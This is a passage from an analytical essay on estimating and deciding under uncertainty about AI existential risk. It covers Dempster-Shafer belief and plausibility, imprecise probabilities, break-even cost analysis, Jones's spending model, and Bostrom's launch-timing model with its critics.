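Ord and his colleagues say an argument can fail because its theory is wrong, its model leaves something out, or somebody makes a mistake in the calculation. Lord Kelvin, for example, estimated in the nineteenth century that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, based on how fast it should have cooled. Its true age is about 4.5 billion years. Kelvin's estimate left out the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody had discovered, and better temperature measurements would not have revealed it. The paper's main example of a failed model is Castle Bravo, but Bates and Chadwick have since refuted the paper's lithium-7 explanation.

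Even without Bravo, the cases suggest that omissions do more damage than imprecise inputs. Kelvin left out a source of heat, Rasmussen's team left out the operators who turned off the pumps, and the collider report left out the effect of survival on the evidence. A forecaster can allow for imprecise inputs by using wider ranges, but can't set a range for a factor nobody has thought of.

Adding independent arguments makes a safety case more reliable. The later safety report on the LHC first argued that any tiny black holes would evaporate at once. It added that if they didn't, they would keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced black holes that stopped inside the Earth and destroyed it. If they were both stable and neutral, they would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If two arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed,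 and their flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. In practice the arguments share some physics, so the improvement is smaller. Ord and his colleagues thought the LHC's case was still not enough for stakes of this size. The collider has run for years without harm.

The formula affects AI estimates differently because they aren't tiny and the arguments behind them are much less secure. Suppose, generously, that Carlsmith's six-step argument for a 5% risk has an even chance of being sound. If the risk is 1% when the argument is flawed, the total is 3%. If it is 50%, the total is 27.5%. An error in Carlsmith's argument could therefore move the risk a long way in either direction, while an error in a collider's safety case can almost only raise it, since the claimed figure is already close to zero.

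## Can uncertainty be stated without a single probability?

A 5% risk estimate looks the same whether it comes from thousands of past cases or from one person's guess. Suppose Ana has flipped a coin a thousand times and got 500 heads, while Ben has just found a coin in a drawer. Both give their next flip a 50% chance of heads, but, as in Scott Alexander's coin example, new flips should change Ben's estimate much more than Ana's.

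To keep track of this difference, each of them can hold a probability distribution over the coin's bias. The usual choice is a beta distribution, whose two parameters, $a$ and $b$, work like counts of heads and tails. Ben thinks every bias is equally likely, so he starts with $a = b = 1$. Ana started there too, but her flips have raised both counts to 501. After $h$ more heads and $t$ more tails, the chance of heads on the next flip is

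$$P(\text{heads}) = \frac{a+h}{a+b+h+t}$$

| | Estimate before | 95% range before | Estimate after 7 heads in 10 | 95% range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50% | 47 to 53% | 50.2% | 47 to 53% |
| Ben | 50% | 2.5 to 97.5% | 66.7% | 39 to 89% |

Two forecasters of AI risk can give the same probability with different degrees of confidence. Suppose both give a 5% chance that an AI system will steal a large sum of money in any given year. One holds this view loosely (a beta distribution with $a = 1$, $b = 19$) and the other firmly ($a = 50$, $b = 950$). If a theft happens in the first year, the loose estimate rises to 9.5% and the firm one to 5.1%. A forecaster can convey how firm an estimate is by saying, for example, "5%, but one theft would nearly double it".

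Stating a distribution over possible probabilities doesn't change what a forecaster should bet on a single event, because only the distribution's average matters there. The forecaster also needs a reason to choose one distribution over another. A forecaster who doesn't know even the order of magnitude of a risk might spread their belief evenly over the powers of ten from one in 10 billion to certainty. The average is then 4.3%, although half the distribution lies below one in 100,000. If the range starts at $10^{-20}$ instead, the average is 2.2%, and the forecaster has no reason to prefer either starting point.

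Poor data can make a danger look smaller. Suppose two satellites will collide if they come within 20 metres of each other, and the best estimate is that they will pass through the same point at the same moment. If the typical tracking error is 20 metres in each direction, the chance of a collision is 39%. With an error of 200 metres it is 0.5%, and with 2 kilometres it is 0.005%. *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016) argues that every method whose degrees of belief add up like probabilities can give this kind of false reassurance, because it tends to give some false claims a high probability.

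### Belief and Plausibility

An expert could state ignorance separately from the strength of the evidence, as Lohn (2026) proposes in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. In Lohn's example, you have seen only three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. The Belief is the strength of the evidence that a star will come up, which is 1/6 because you know of one star on six faces. The Plausibility is how far a star remains possible, which is 4/6 because four faces might have one. If someone insists on a single probability, you might say 1/3, because one of the three faces you have seen has a star.

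Lohn represents an expert's knowledge as a triplet $[C, N, I]$: certainty that the event will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. The three numbers add up to one, and for the die they are $[1/6, 2/6, 3/6]$. Belief is $C$, and Plausibility is $1 - N$, what remains after removing the evidence against the event.

The mathematics comes from Dempster-Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster began in 1967 and Glenn Shafer developed in a book in 1976. Engineers already use it for reliability and risk analysis, according to Pichon (2025), in *Introduction to belief functions*. Probability theory makes people divide their belief among single outcomes, while Dempster-Shafer theory also lets them assign it to a group of outcomes without dividing it further. Sentz and Ferson (2002), in *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory*, give the example of a machine that one of three parts could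 have broken. An expert gives part A a 30% chance of being the cause and knows nothing about B and C. A common rule for probabilities would split the other 70% equally, at 35% each. In Dempster-Shafer theory the expert can put 70% on "B or C". If $m(S)$ is the share of the evidence that points to the group $S$ and to nothing narrower, then for any claim $A$

$$\text{Bel}(A) = \sum_{S \subseteq A} m(S) \qquad \text{Pl}(A) = \sum_{S \cap A \neq \emptyset} m(S)$$

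Belief adds up the evidence that points entirely to $A$, and Plausibility adds up all the evidence compatible with $A$. Part B therefore has a Belief of 0 and a Plausibility of 0.7.

Lohn uses triplets to reinterpret the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, published in 2024, in which sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 0.1% and concerned participants put it at 25%. Lohn turns a triplet into a probability by leaving out the ignorance and dividing $C$ by $C + N$. Under this conversion, the two groups could have had exactly the same evidence for a catastrophe.

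| | $C$ (Belief) | $N$ | $I$ | Plausibility | $C/(C+N)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.5005 | 0.1% |
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 0.9985 | 25% |

In this example the sceptic has a lot of evidence that no catastrophe will happen, and the concerned participant has almost none either way. Their probabilities are 250 times apart because they disagree about how much evidence there is against a catastrophe. Lohn presents this only as a mathematical possibility, and nobody asked the participants the extra question that would have settled whether it was true of them. Their stated reasons suggest that their Beliefs did differ, since the concerned group cited a precedent for extinction and the sceptics cited evidence against sudden change.

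The result also depends on the conversion rule. Philippe Smets proposed dividing the ignorance equally between the outcomes, which would give the sceptic in the table a probability of 25% and the concerned participant about 50%. A triplet with this much ignorance hardly constrains the probability. An analyst also has to assume a rule to work backwards from a stated probability to a triplet.

Experts may not all mean the same thing by "probability." According to Lohn, an expert who says 25% could mean $[0.25, 0.75, 0]$ if they fully understand the odds, $[0.001, 0.003, 0.996]$ if they have almost no evidence, or $[0.25, 0, 0.75]$ if they are reporting how strong the case for a catastrophe is.

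### Combining two experts

Suppose expert A is 15% confident that there will be a catastrophe and expert B is 20% confident. In one of Lohn's cases, both experts put the rest of their confidence in there being no catastrophe, so the triplets are $[0.15, 0.85, 0]$ and $[0.2, 0.8, 0]$. If the experts have independent evidence, the analyst multiplies their numbers.

| | B: catastrophe (0.2) | B: no catastrophe (0.8) |
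|---|---|---|
| **A: catastrophe (0.15)** | 0.03 | 0.12, conflict |
| **A: no catastrophe (0.85)** | 0.17, conflict | 0.68 |

The experts contradict each other on 0.29 of the total. Dempster's rule discards that part and scales up the rest, so the Belief in a catastrophe is $0.03/0.71$, or 0.042. Plausibility is also 0.042, because no ignorance is left. Ron Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance instead, which gives the triplet $[0.03, 0.68, 0.29]$, a Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.32.

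In Lohn's opposite case, the rest of each expert's confidence is ignorance, so the triplets are $[0.15, 0, 0.85]$ and $[0.2, 0, 0.8]$. Neither expert has evidence against a catastrophe, so Plausibility is 1, there is no conflict, and the two rules agree. A catastrophe is left unsupported only if both experts' evidence fails, so Belief is $1 - 0.85 \times 0.8 = 0.32$.

Between these extremes, an analyst might consider both experts only 30% reliable and move the other 70% of each triplet to ignorance. If the two experts have read the same articles, the analyst shouldn't count their evidence twice. In that case, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which works much like averaging.

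| What the experts meant | Method | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rest is certainty against | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| The rest is certainty against | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| The rest is ignorance | Either rule | 0.32 | 1 |
| Certainty against, but 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Certainty against, but 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |
| The same, with shared evidence | Logarithmic pooling | 0.052 | 0.75 |

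Two experts' estimates of "15%" and "20%" can combine to give a Belief anywhere from 0.03 to 0.32, depending mostly on whether the experts meant the other 85% and 80% as the probability that the event won't happen or as "don't know". Surveys of AI risk don't ask which they meant. The choice between Dempster's and Yager's rules hardly affects the Belief here.

The figure of 0.042 looks strange because it is lower than either expert's estimate. Bayes' rule gives the same answer if both experts started at 50% and independent evidence lowered their estimates of catastrophe to 15% and 20%. If the evidence instead raised their estimates from 1%, the combined probability is 81%. Dempster's rule does not include a starting probability, so an analyst who applies it to ordinary probabilities is treating 50% as neutral, which few people would do for extinction.

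### Paradoxes and Pearl's objections

Combination rules can also give absurd results. In an example by Lotfi Zadeh, which Sentz and Ferson describe, one doctor is 99% sure a patient has meningitis and another is 99% sure it is concussion. Each gives a 1% chance of a brain tumour. Dempster's rule discards everything on which the doctors conflict, so the combined result is certainty that the patient has a tumour.

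The same could happen with AI experts. Suppose one is 99% sure that AI progress will stall, another is 99% sure that people will keep control of a superintelligence, and each gives the remaining 1% to extinction. Dempster's rule makes extinction certain, and so does multiplying the ordinary probabilities. If each expert moves one percentage point from their own expected outcome to the other's, extinction falls to about 0.5%. The absurd result arises because each expert treats the other's expected outcome as impossible, which is one reason to discount experts for reliability before combining them. Yager's rule avoids this result but gives extinction a Belief of 0.0001 and a Plausibility of 1, a range so wide that it is almost uninformative.

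Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on Bayesian networks, raises a more basic objection in *Reasoning with Belief Functions* (1990). He argues that Belief measures the probability that the evidence proves a claim, not the probability that the claim is true. An engineer deciding whether to replace a part wants to know how likely the part is to be faulty, even if nobody could prove that it is.

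Pearl's story of a sandwich shows how Belief can mislead. Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich, and Peter guesses which by tossing a fair coin. Paul wins $1,000 if Peter is right. Paul's chance of winning is 50% whatever is in the sandwich, but his Belief is zero because neither side of the coin guarantees a win. If Mary tells him the filling, his Belief rises to 0.5, whether it's ham or turkey. Someone who acted on Belief would pay Mary to reveal the filling, although the answer can't affect the odds. A regulator who restricted AI systems whenever Belief in a danger passed 0.3 could likewise end up restricting them after a test, whatever its result, but not before it.

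Dempster's rule can also remove ignorance without evidence to justify it. Suppose a court has found one of three prisoners guilty, and each has a one-in-three chance of being that prisoner. A jailer who knows the verdict tells prisoner 1 that prisoner 2 is innocent. The jailer would never name prisoner 1, and nobody knows whom he would name if prisoner 1 were guilty. Depending on that choice, the chance that prisoner 1 is guilty is now anywhere from 0 to 50%. Dempster's rule gives a Belief and a Plausibility of exactly 0.5, as if the jailer's habits were known. Pearl therefore denies that the gap between Plausibility and Belief measures ignorance, although Lohn uses it that way.

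Shafer, in *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions*, replies that the prisoner puzzle was originally about ordinary probability. Anyone who just removes prisoner 2 from the list and rescales also gets 50%, and the remedy in both theories is to model how the jailer chooses what to say. This defends the theory well but makes it less useful for AI, where nobody has a model of how the evidence reaches them. Pearl, in *Rejoinder to Comments on "Reasoning With Belief Functions"*, notes that everyone in the debate, including the theory's supporters, acknowledged problems with using it to guide decisions.

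Lohn accepts that the rules can produce "strange and varied outcomes" and calls this an important shortcoming, but answers that even Pearl considers Belief and Plausibility a rich language for describing evidence. Pearl does write this in his abstract, but he adds in the next sentence that the available methods for combining evidence can't use this richness and are challenged by simpler methods. His praise supports asking experts Lohn's questions, but not combining their answers with Dempster's rule.

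### Sets of probabilities and probability boxes

Another approach keeps ordinary probability but uses a set of probabilities instead of one. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*, Seamus Bradley considers the claim that the world will have warmed by more than four degrees by 2080. Someone who gives this claim a probability of 0.75 may have no evidence that favors 0.75 over 0.75001 or 0.7497. They can instead hold a set of probabilities that contains all of these numbers. The lowest and highest members of the set are the lower and upper probability.

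A probability box, or p-box, does the same for a quantity such as the level of ability at which AI becomes dangerous. For each value, it gives the lowest and highest chance that the quantity falls below that value. The earlier example counted ability in doublings above today's level. On that scale, the danger level might, for example, have a standard deviation of 3 doublings and an expected value anywhere from 11 to 17.

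| Chance that the danger begins within | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 doublings | 1% | 37% |
| 14 doublings | 16% | 84% |
| 18 doublings | 63% | 99% |

If the forecast of ability is again 10 doublings with a standard deviation of 2, the chance of crossing the danger level is between 3% and 39%. If the chance of a catastrophe after that is between 1% and 50%, the risk is between about 0.03% and 20%. A Monte Carlo simulation would need a weight for every value between 11 and 17 to average the results into one number. The p-box leaves out the weights because nobody has evidence for them.

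*Constructing Probability Boxes and Dempster-Shafer Structures* (Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues, 2003) reviews ways to combine bounds from several experts. Suppose one expert puts the risk between 0.1% and 2%, and another between 1% and 25%. An analyst who trusts both can keep only the overlap, 1% to 2%. One who thinks either might be wrong has to keep the whole span, 0.1% to 25%. The narrow range looks more informative, but it would be wrong if either expert were mistaken.

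To update a set of probabilities, you apply Bayes' rule to every member. If the set is too large, new evidence may not narrow its bounds. Suppose Ben, who knows nothing about his coin, adopts every possible beta distribution. His bounds on the chance of heads are then 0 and 100%. After 70 heads in 100 flips they are still 0 and 100%, because the set includes distributions that 100 flips barely change, such as the one you might hold after seeing a million tails. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* treats this as a serious problem for anyone who wants the set to include everything compatible with the evidence.

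Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, replies that a large class of sets avoids this inertia. For example, Ben could include only the beta distributions with $a + b = 2$. His bounds would still start at 0% and 100%, but they would narrow to 58% and 75% after 7 heads in 10 flips, and to 69% and 71% after 70 in 100. To exclude the stubborn views, he has to make a judgement that he can't get from the evidence. The method also needs outcomes to count, and there are none for human extinction, so the bounds would stay at 0% and 100%.

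A set of probabilities can also become less precise when you learn something, which statisticians call dilation. In the sandwich story, the chance that Peter's coin landed heads is exactly 50%, while the chance that Mary made ham could be anything. Suppose heads means that he guesses ham, and you learn that he guessed right. The coin landed heads only if the sandwich is ham, so the chance of heads could now be anything. The same happens if you learn that he guessed wrong. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) treats this loss of precision as a sign of confusion in the model. *The boxer, the wrestler, and the coin flip, again* (Gelman, 2011) discusses an equivalent puzzle and quotes a reader who doubts that sets of probabilities have to behave this way.

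Dempster's rule fails in the opposite direction. On learning that Peter guessed right, it leaves the coin at 50% but also gives ham a Belief and a Plausibility of exactly 0.5, though nobody has looked at the sandwich. Neither method handles links between well-understood and unknown quantities in a way that everyone accepts, and models of AI risk contain many such links.

### Practice, scoring and a Plausibility near 1

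Forecasters have practised with probabilities for decades and can measure their accuracy with scoring rules. Lohn concedes that Belief and Plausibility estimates may be less accurate for lack of this practice, and that policymakers should be as sceptical of them as of any expert's probability. But they might be more accurate if an expert's reliability is easier to judge than the truth of the expert's claim, as it can be with witnesses in court. Lohn's main reply is that the primary aim is to think and communicate more clearly about risk, not to be more accurate.

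An expert who gives a range can avoid ever being wrong by making it wide enough. No outcome would contradict someone who gives every question a Belief of 0 and a Plausibility of 1. A scoring rule would have to penalise wide ranges enough to discourage vagueness, but not so much that experts go back to giving a single number. Until researchers settle how large the penalty should be, they can't use a track record to choose between two experts' ranges, even on questions that resolve within a year.

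A Plausibility near 1 is also easy to misread. Lohn expects our great ignorance about AI to produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" that could motivate more aggressive policy. But ignorance raises the Plausibility of good outcomes just as much. For the concerned participant in Lohn's example, a catastrophe has a Plausibility of 0.9985 and the absence of one has 0.9995. Similarly, every untested food additive would have a Plausibility near 1 of causing cancer. Ranking dangers by Plausibility alone would therefore mostly put the least-studied ones first.

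Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for a probability, rather than rely on Plausibility alone, and add two questions: how strong is the evidence that this will happen, and how strong is the evidence that it won't? An expert can answer both in words, without any combination rule, and the answers would distinguish two experts who both say 25%. More research may change the estimate little if the expert has strong evidence on both sides, but a single good study could move it almost anywhere if the expert has hardly any.

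## What can be decided without a reliable probability?

A decision-maker may only need to know whether the probability is above or below some threshold. Break-even analysis finds that threshold by calculating how high the risk must be for a measure to be worth taking.

Suppose a government is considering a safety measure that costs $1.2 trillion and removes a tenth of the risk of a disaster. It puts the loss from the disaster at $800 trillion, which is the death of 800 million people at $1 million each. If the risk is $p$, the measure saves an expected $0.1 \times p \times 800$ trillion dollars. The saving equals the cost when

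$$p = \frac{1.2}{0.1 \times 800} = 1.5\%$$

The Forecasting Research Institute's published estimates lie on both sides of this figure.

| AI kills at least 10% of humanity | Probability | Expected saving | Worth $1.2 trillion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, by 2030 | 0.3% | $0.24 trillion | No |
| AI forecasters, by 2030 | 0.47% | $0.38 trillion | No |
| Expert panel, by 2050 | 2% | $1.6 trillion | Yes |
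| AI forecasters, by 2050 | 6% | $4.8 trillion | Yes |

The experts and the AI forecasters agree on the decision at both dates, although their estimates for 2050 differ by a factor of three. How long the measure lasts matters more. It is worthwhile if it protects people until 2050, but not if it lapses in 2030.

The other inputs matter as much as the risk. The break-even point rises to 15% if the measure removes only a hundredth of the risk, and falls to 0.15% if each life counts for $10 million. If the measure costs only $10 billion, the break-even point falls to about 0.01%, below even the 0.12% that the sceptics gave in the institute's 2023 study. People who disagree about the risk by a factor of a hundred can therefore agree on a cheap measure, as long as it removes a tenth of the risk.

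### When the unknown metric matters

A better forecast of AI capability can change the decision only if the break-even point lies between the risks at different levels of capability. The expert panel gave a 1% chance of catastrophe by 2050 if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. The break-even point of 1.5% lies between these, so the forecast matters, and the measure is worth taking if the chance of rapid progress is above 12.5%. The panel's answers imply that this chance is about 25%.

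For 2030, the panel gave 0.08% and 1%. Both are below 1.5%, so the measure wouldn't be worthwhile even if everyone knew that progress would be rapid. By contrast, the answers of the concerned forecasters in the 2023 study imply a 23% risk once AI outperforms people at nearly everything, so for them the measure is worthwhile if the chance of such AI is above 6.5%. They put that chance at 88%, so no plausible revision would change their decision.

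### How much to spend

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, uses the same kind of comparison to calculate a budget. US government agencies value an average American life at about $10 million. As Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, points out, avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per person. In his model, people spend a share $s$ of their income on safety for about ten years, after which extinction either happens or doesn't. The best share satisfies

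$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \eta \times \delta \times V$$

Here $\delta$ is the risk of extinction, $\eta$ is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and $V$ is the value of a person's remaining life, about 180 times a year's consumption. With a risk of 1% and a cautious $\eta$ of 0.01, the right-hand side is 1.8%.

Jones is more optimistic about what money can do in his main case, where he assumes that half of the 1% risk is avoidable and that spending a whole year's output would remove half of that avoidable part. The best budget is then 15.8% of output every year for a decade, or 8.3% if the risk is 0.5%. Jones also drew the unknown inputs at random from wide ranges, with the risk anywhere from 0 to 2%. The average best budget was above 8%, even though he put no value on future generations.

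In the main case of his equation, the best budget is zero if the risk over the decade is below about 0.24%. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave 0.38% for extinction by AI by 2100, which is about 0.05% per decade if the risk is spread evenly. On the same assumption, the AI experts' 3% is about 0.4% per decade, so the two groups' estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

The effect of spending is just as uncertain. With a 1% risk, the best budget is zero if spending a whole year's output would remove less than about 15% of the avoidable risk. Nobody has measured how much each dollar reduces the risk, and no capability metric would do so. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York notes the huge uncertainty about the inputs but praises Jones for tackling an important problem despite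 the lack of data.

### How much risk to accept

The spending model assumes that somebody will develop advanced AI. In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Jones asks whether people should accept the technology if it raises economic growth to 10% a year but might kill everyone. The answer depends mostly on risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. With a risk aversion of 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction can be worthwhile. With a risk aversion of 2 or 3, the highest acceptable risk is 2% or less, according to Jones's slides from July 2025.

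A simplified calculation shows why the answer changes so much. Suppose AI either kills everyone or makes everyone permanently richer, and a year of life at today's income is worth 4.5 times a year's consumption (Jones's figure of 180 years' consumption, spread over 40 years). The table gives the highest acceptable chance of extinction.

| Risk aversion | If people become 10 times richer | If people become 1,000 times richer |
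|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 61% |
| 2 | 17% | 18% |
| 3 | 10% | 10% |

With a risk aversion above 1, even unlimited wealth adds only a limited amount of well-being, so after the first tenfold gain, further gains justify little extra risk. Growth without AI lowers all these figures, because people would get part of the gain anyway. Tom Houlden adds this growth to Jones's model in *'The AI Dilemma'*, a summary and extension of Jones's paper, and finds that it weakens the case for accepting high risks.

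Risk aversion is a trait of people, so even perfect knowledge of AI's abilities would not settle this disagreement. But Jones also found that fairly large risks become acceptable again if AI lets people live longer, because an extra decade of good health may add as much to a rich person's life as the decade before, while a tenth car adds little.

### When to launch

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) models how launching superintelligence would affect the life expectancy of people alive today, who have an average of 40 years left. If it turns out well, the model assumes that medical advances keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it turns out badly, everyone dies at once. Launching today then increases life expectancy as long as $(1-p) \times 1{,}400 > 40$, where $p$ is the probability of the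 bad outcome. This holds for any $p$ below 97%. If superintelligence adds only 20 years of life, the limit is 33%.

Bostrom compares the choice to risky surgery for a fatal illness, because about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence. A patient may do better to wait for a more skilful surgeon, but could die in the meantime. To find the best date, Bostrom assumes that safety research cuts the risk by a fixed fraction $g$ each year. Let $p_0$ be the risk of launching today, $r = -\ln(1-g)$, and $m_0 = 1/40$ and $m_1 = 1/1{,}400$ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. The best time to launch is

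$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{p_0\,(m_0 + r)}{m_0 - m_1}\right)$$

or immediately if this is negative. In other words, people should launch once the risk drops below $(m_0 - m_1)/(m_0 + r)$. Each year of waiting costs about 2.5% of people their chance of a very long life, so waiting makes sense only while a year of safety research gains more than that.

| Yearly cut in risk | Launch once risk is below | Wait if risk is 5% today | Wait if 20% | Wait if 50% | Wait if 95% |
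|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | none | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom's paper prints 14.3 years instead of 31 in the top right corner. A reader who reprogrammed the model noticed the mistake, and the formula confirms the correction.)

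If the risk is 50% today, the best wait is longest when safety research progresses at a moderate pace. If progress is very slow, waiting brings too little benefit, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough.

The model doesn't need a scale of ability, but it depends on two other unknowns, today's risk and the speed of safety research. Bostrom tabulates the results for risks from 1% to 99% and for safety progress from zero to 99% a year, without estimating either unknown.

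The results also depend on how people value the future. If they count each later year of life 3% less than the one before, the highest risk at which an immediate launch beats never launching falls from 97% to 44%. If life after the launch is also twice as good, that risk threshold rises to 72%.

In a fuller version of Bostrom's model, safety research speeds up once developers have a finished system to study. His scenarios assume that it cuts the risk by 70% a year for the first 3.6 months and 25% a year for the following year, so the risk roughly halves in 1.3 years. The best plan is then often to develop the system quickly and pause for a few months or years before releasing it, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". That advice depends on the assumed burst of progress, for which he has no data.

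### Objections to Bostrom's model

The mathematician Olle Häggström, who counts Bostrom among the biggest influences on his thinking about AI, calls the paper's position abhorrent. In *Full speed ahead!*, he says most people would not accept anything like a 20% chance of dying in an AI disaster for the prospect of living to 1,000. The paper also leaves future generations out of its calculation and doesn't mention consent. Häggström wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds a superintelligence.

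A reader in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* tested how much leaving out future generations matters by assuming that people would accept a 10% cut in their own life expectancy to make the launch safer for their descendants. With a 20% risk and 10% safety progress a year, the wait grows from 8 months to 11 years, and people can still expect to live about 1,000 years. None of the launches that Bostrom's main table puts at "as soon as possible" remains immediate, and every wait becomes at least four years longer. This is the most damaging objection because it keeps the whole model and adds one preference that many people have.

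Others in the discussion pointed out that the model has only two outcomes, very long life and death. It leaves out medical progress from ordinary research or less general AI, as well as futures worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. Bostrom does test a fall in the death rate before launch, which makes longer waits optimal, but he doesn't give it a probability.

Bostrom replied that the interests of people alive today aren't all that matters, but that they deserve some weight in a larger view. The paper doesn't support any particular policy, and it lists ways a pause could backfire. For example, work could move to less careful countries or to the military, or computing power could accumulate and cause a sudden jump when the pause ends.

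*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), an earlier model of the same trade-off, points to a conflict of interest. Binder was surprised how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, but found that selfish actors should accept even more risk. If the people deciding when to launch care mainly about their own survival, they will launch earlier than their descendants would want.

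### Choosing the option that fails least

Bostrom's tables give the best date for someone who knows today's risk and the speed of safety research. Nobody knows either, so a decision-maker could look for a plan that does reasonably well whatever the true values are. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation developed robust decision making to find such plans. The method is meant for deep uncertainty, where people can't agree on the probabilities or even on the right model.

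Analysts use a computer model to test a list of options in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, without deciding how likely each future is. They then measure each option's regret, the difference between its result and that of the best option in the same future. They search for the conditions under which a promising option fails badly, and change the option to reduce those failures.

A small example applies this to Bostrom's formula for life expectancy. It compares four waiting times in four futures. Each number is the years of life expectancy that people lose compared with the best of the four waiting times.

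| Future | Launch now | Wait 5 years | Wait 10 years | Wait 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% risk, falling 10% a year | 0 | 126 | 250 | 365 |
| 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 209 | 34 | 0 | 33 |
| 50% risk, falling 1% a year | 0 | 47 | 94 | 139 |
| 95% risk, falling 10% a year | 717 | 239 | 49 | 0 |
| Worst case | 717 | 239 | 250 | 365 |

Waiting five years is not the best choice in any of the table's futures, but its worst result is the least bad. This conclusion depends on which futures are included. If the first is removed, a ten-year wait has the least bad worst result. Leaving out probabilities also means that a far-fetched future counts as much as a likely one. The show notes of *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview with the philosopher, list choosing a plan that minimises regret rather than maximises impact among the things that go wrong.

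A better plan would start with a short pause and extend it only if the risk proves high and safety research is reducing it quickly. Capability thresholds are a simple plan of this kind, under which developers promise to add safeguards once tests show that a model has a certain ability.

Analysts have used robust decision making mainly for problems such as water supply and flood protection, where they have good models of rivers and coasts. Researchers studying advanced AI have so far used parts of the approach. Bostrom runs his model over many futures but doesn't search for a plan that works in all of them. The catastrophe stories that Carpenter and colleagues propose could serve as the futures, but they would have underwriters assign each story a probability, which robust decision making avoids.

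### Is ignorance a reason to wait?

People who favour precaution argue that not knowing whether a technology could kill everyone is a reason to hold back. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose a worldwide ban on advanced AI. Others support an indefinite halt even at much lower levels of risk, and ask whether it isn't irresponsible to expose the whole species to a one-in-ten chance of death. In his interview, Ord says it is a mistake to treat "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual.

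Irreversibility is central to this case because a society that launches too early may not get another chance, while one that waits too long can still launch later. As Jones notes, Acemoglu and Lensman showed in 2024 that delaying adoption of a transformative technology can be best when its harms are irreversible. Waiting is most useful if people learn something in the meantime, such as whether a method for controlling AI works.

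Waiting also has irreversible consequences, because people die during the delay. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 310 million people die in five years. If superintelligence could have prevented all those deaths, a five-year delay would save more people alive today than it loses only if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 3.8 percentage points. If superintelligence could have prevented a tenth of them, the threshold would be about 0.4 points. Counting future generations makes the threshold much lower.

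Opponents of precaution also argue that governments have to set priorities and can't act on every danger that nobody has ruled out. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, accept that concrete evidence of an existential risk may come too late. They still want officials to justify burdensome restrictions, especially when the burden falls much more heavily on some people than others. They prefer measures that help however large the risk from superintelligence is. Better defences against hacking are an example, since they work against criminals as well as AI systems.

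Halting every technology with a high Plausibility of disaster would mean halting most new ones, but people who demand firm evidence first may not get it in time, because there is no second trial after a system kills everyone. The two sides disagree mainly about expensive measures. If a measure's break-even risk is far below even the sceptics' estimates, it is justified whichever side is right.

In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley try to justify more than the cheapest measures without appealing to all future generations. They point out that democratic governments can't use that appeal, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today. They rely instead on ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which counts what present citizens would pay for their own safety and already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. This partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor's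 concern about who pays and why, but the analysis still needs a probability, or at least a reason to believe that the risk is above the break-even point.

### What a missing measurement is worth

Decision-makers can also spend time or money on getting better information before they choose. The value of that information is how much better an outcome they can expect if they choose after learning it instead of before. If no possible finding would change their choice, that value is zero.

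Suppose, with the panel's figures for 2050, that there is a 25% chance of rapid progress, with a 5% risk, and a 75% chance of slow progress, with a 1% risk. The average risk is 2%, so adopting the $1.2 trillion measure gains an expected $0.4 trillion after costs. If the government could find out in advance which kind of progress is coming, it would adopt the measure only if progress will be rapid, and would then gain $2.8 trillion. A 25% chance of that gain is worth $0.7 trillion, which is $0.3 trillion more than adopting the measure without the information, so the information is worth $0.3 trillion.

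Knowing how dangerous the systems are could be worth more. Suppose instead that there is a one-in-ten chance that people will lose control of advanced AI, and that the risk is 18.2% if they do and 0.2% if they don't. The average is again 2%.

| What the government learns | Expected gain from the measure | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0.40 trillion | none |
| Whether progress will be rapid | $0.70 trillion | $0.30 trillion |
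| Whether control will fail, from a test that is right 80% of the time | $0.88 trillion | $0.48 trillion |
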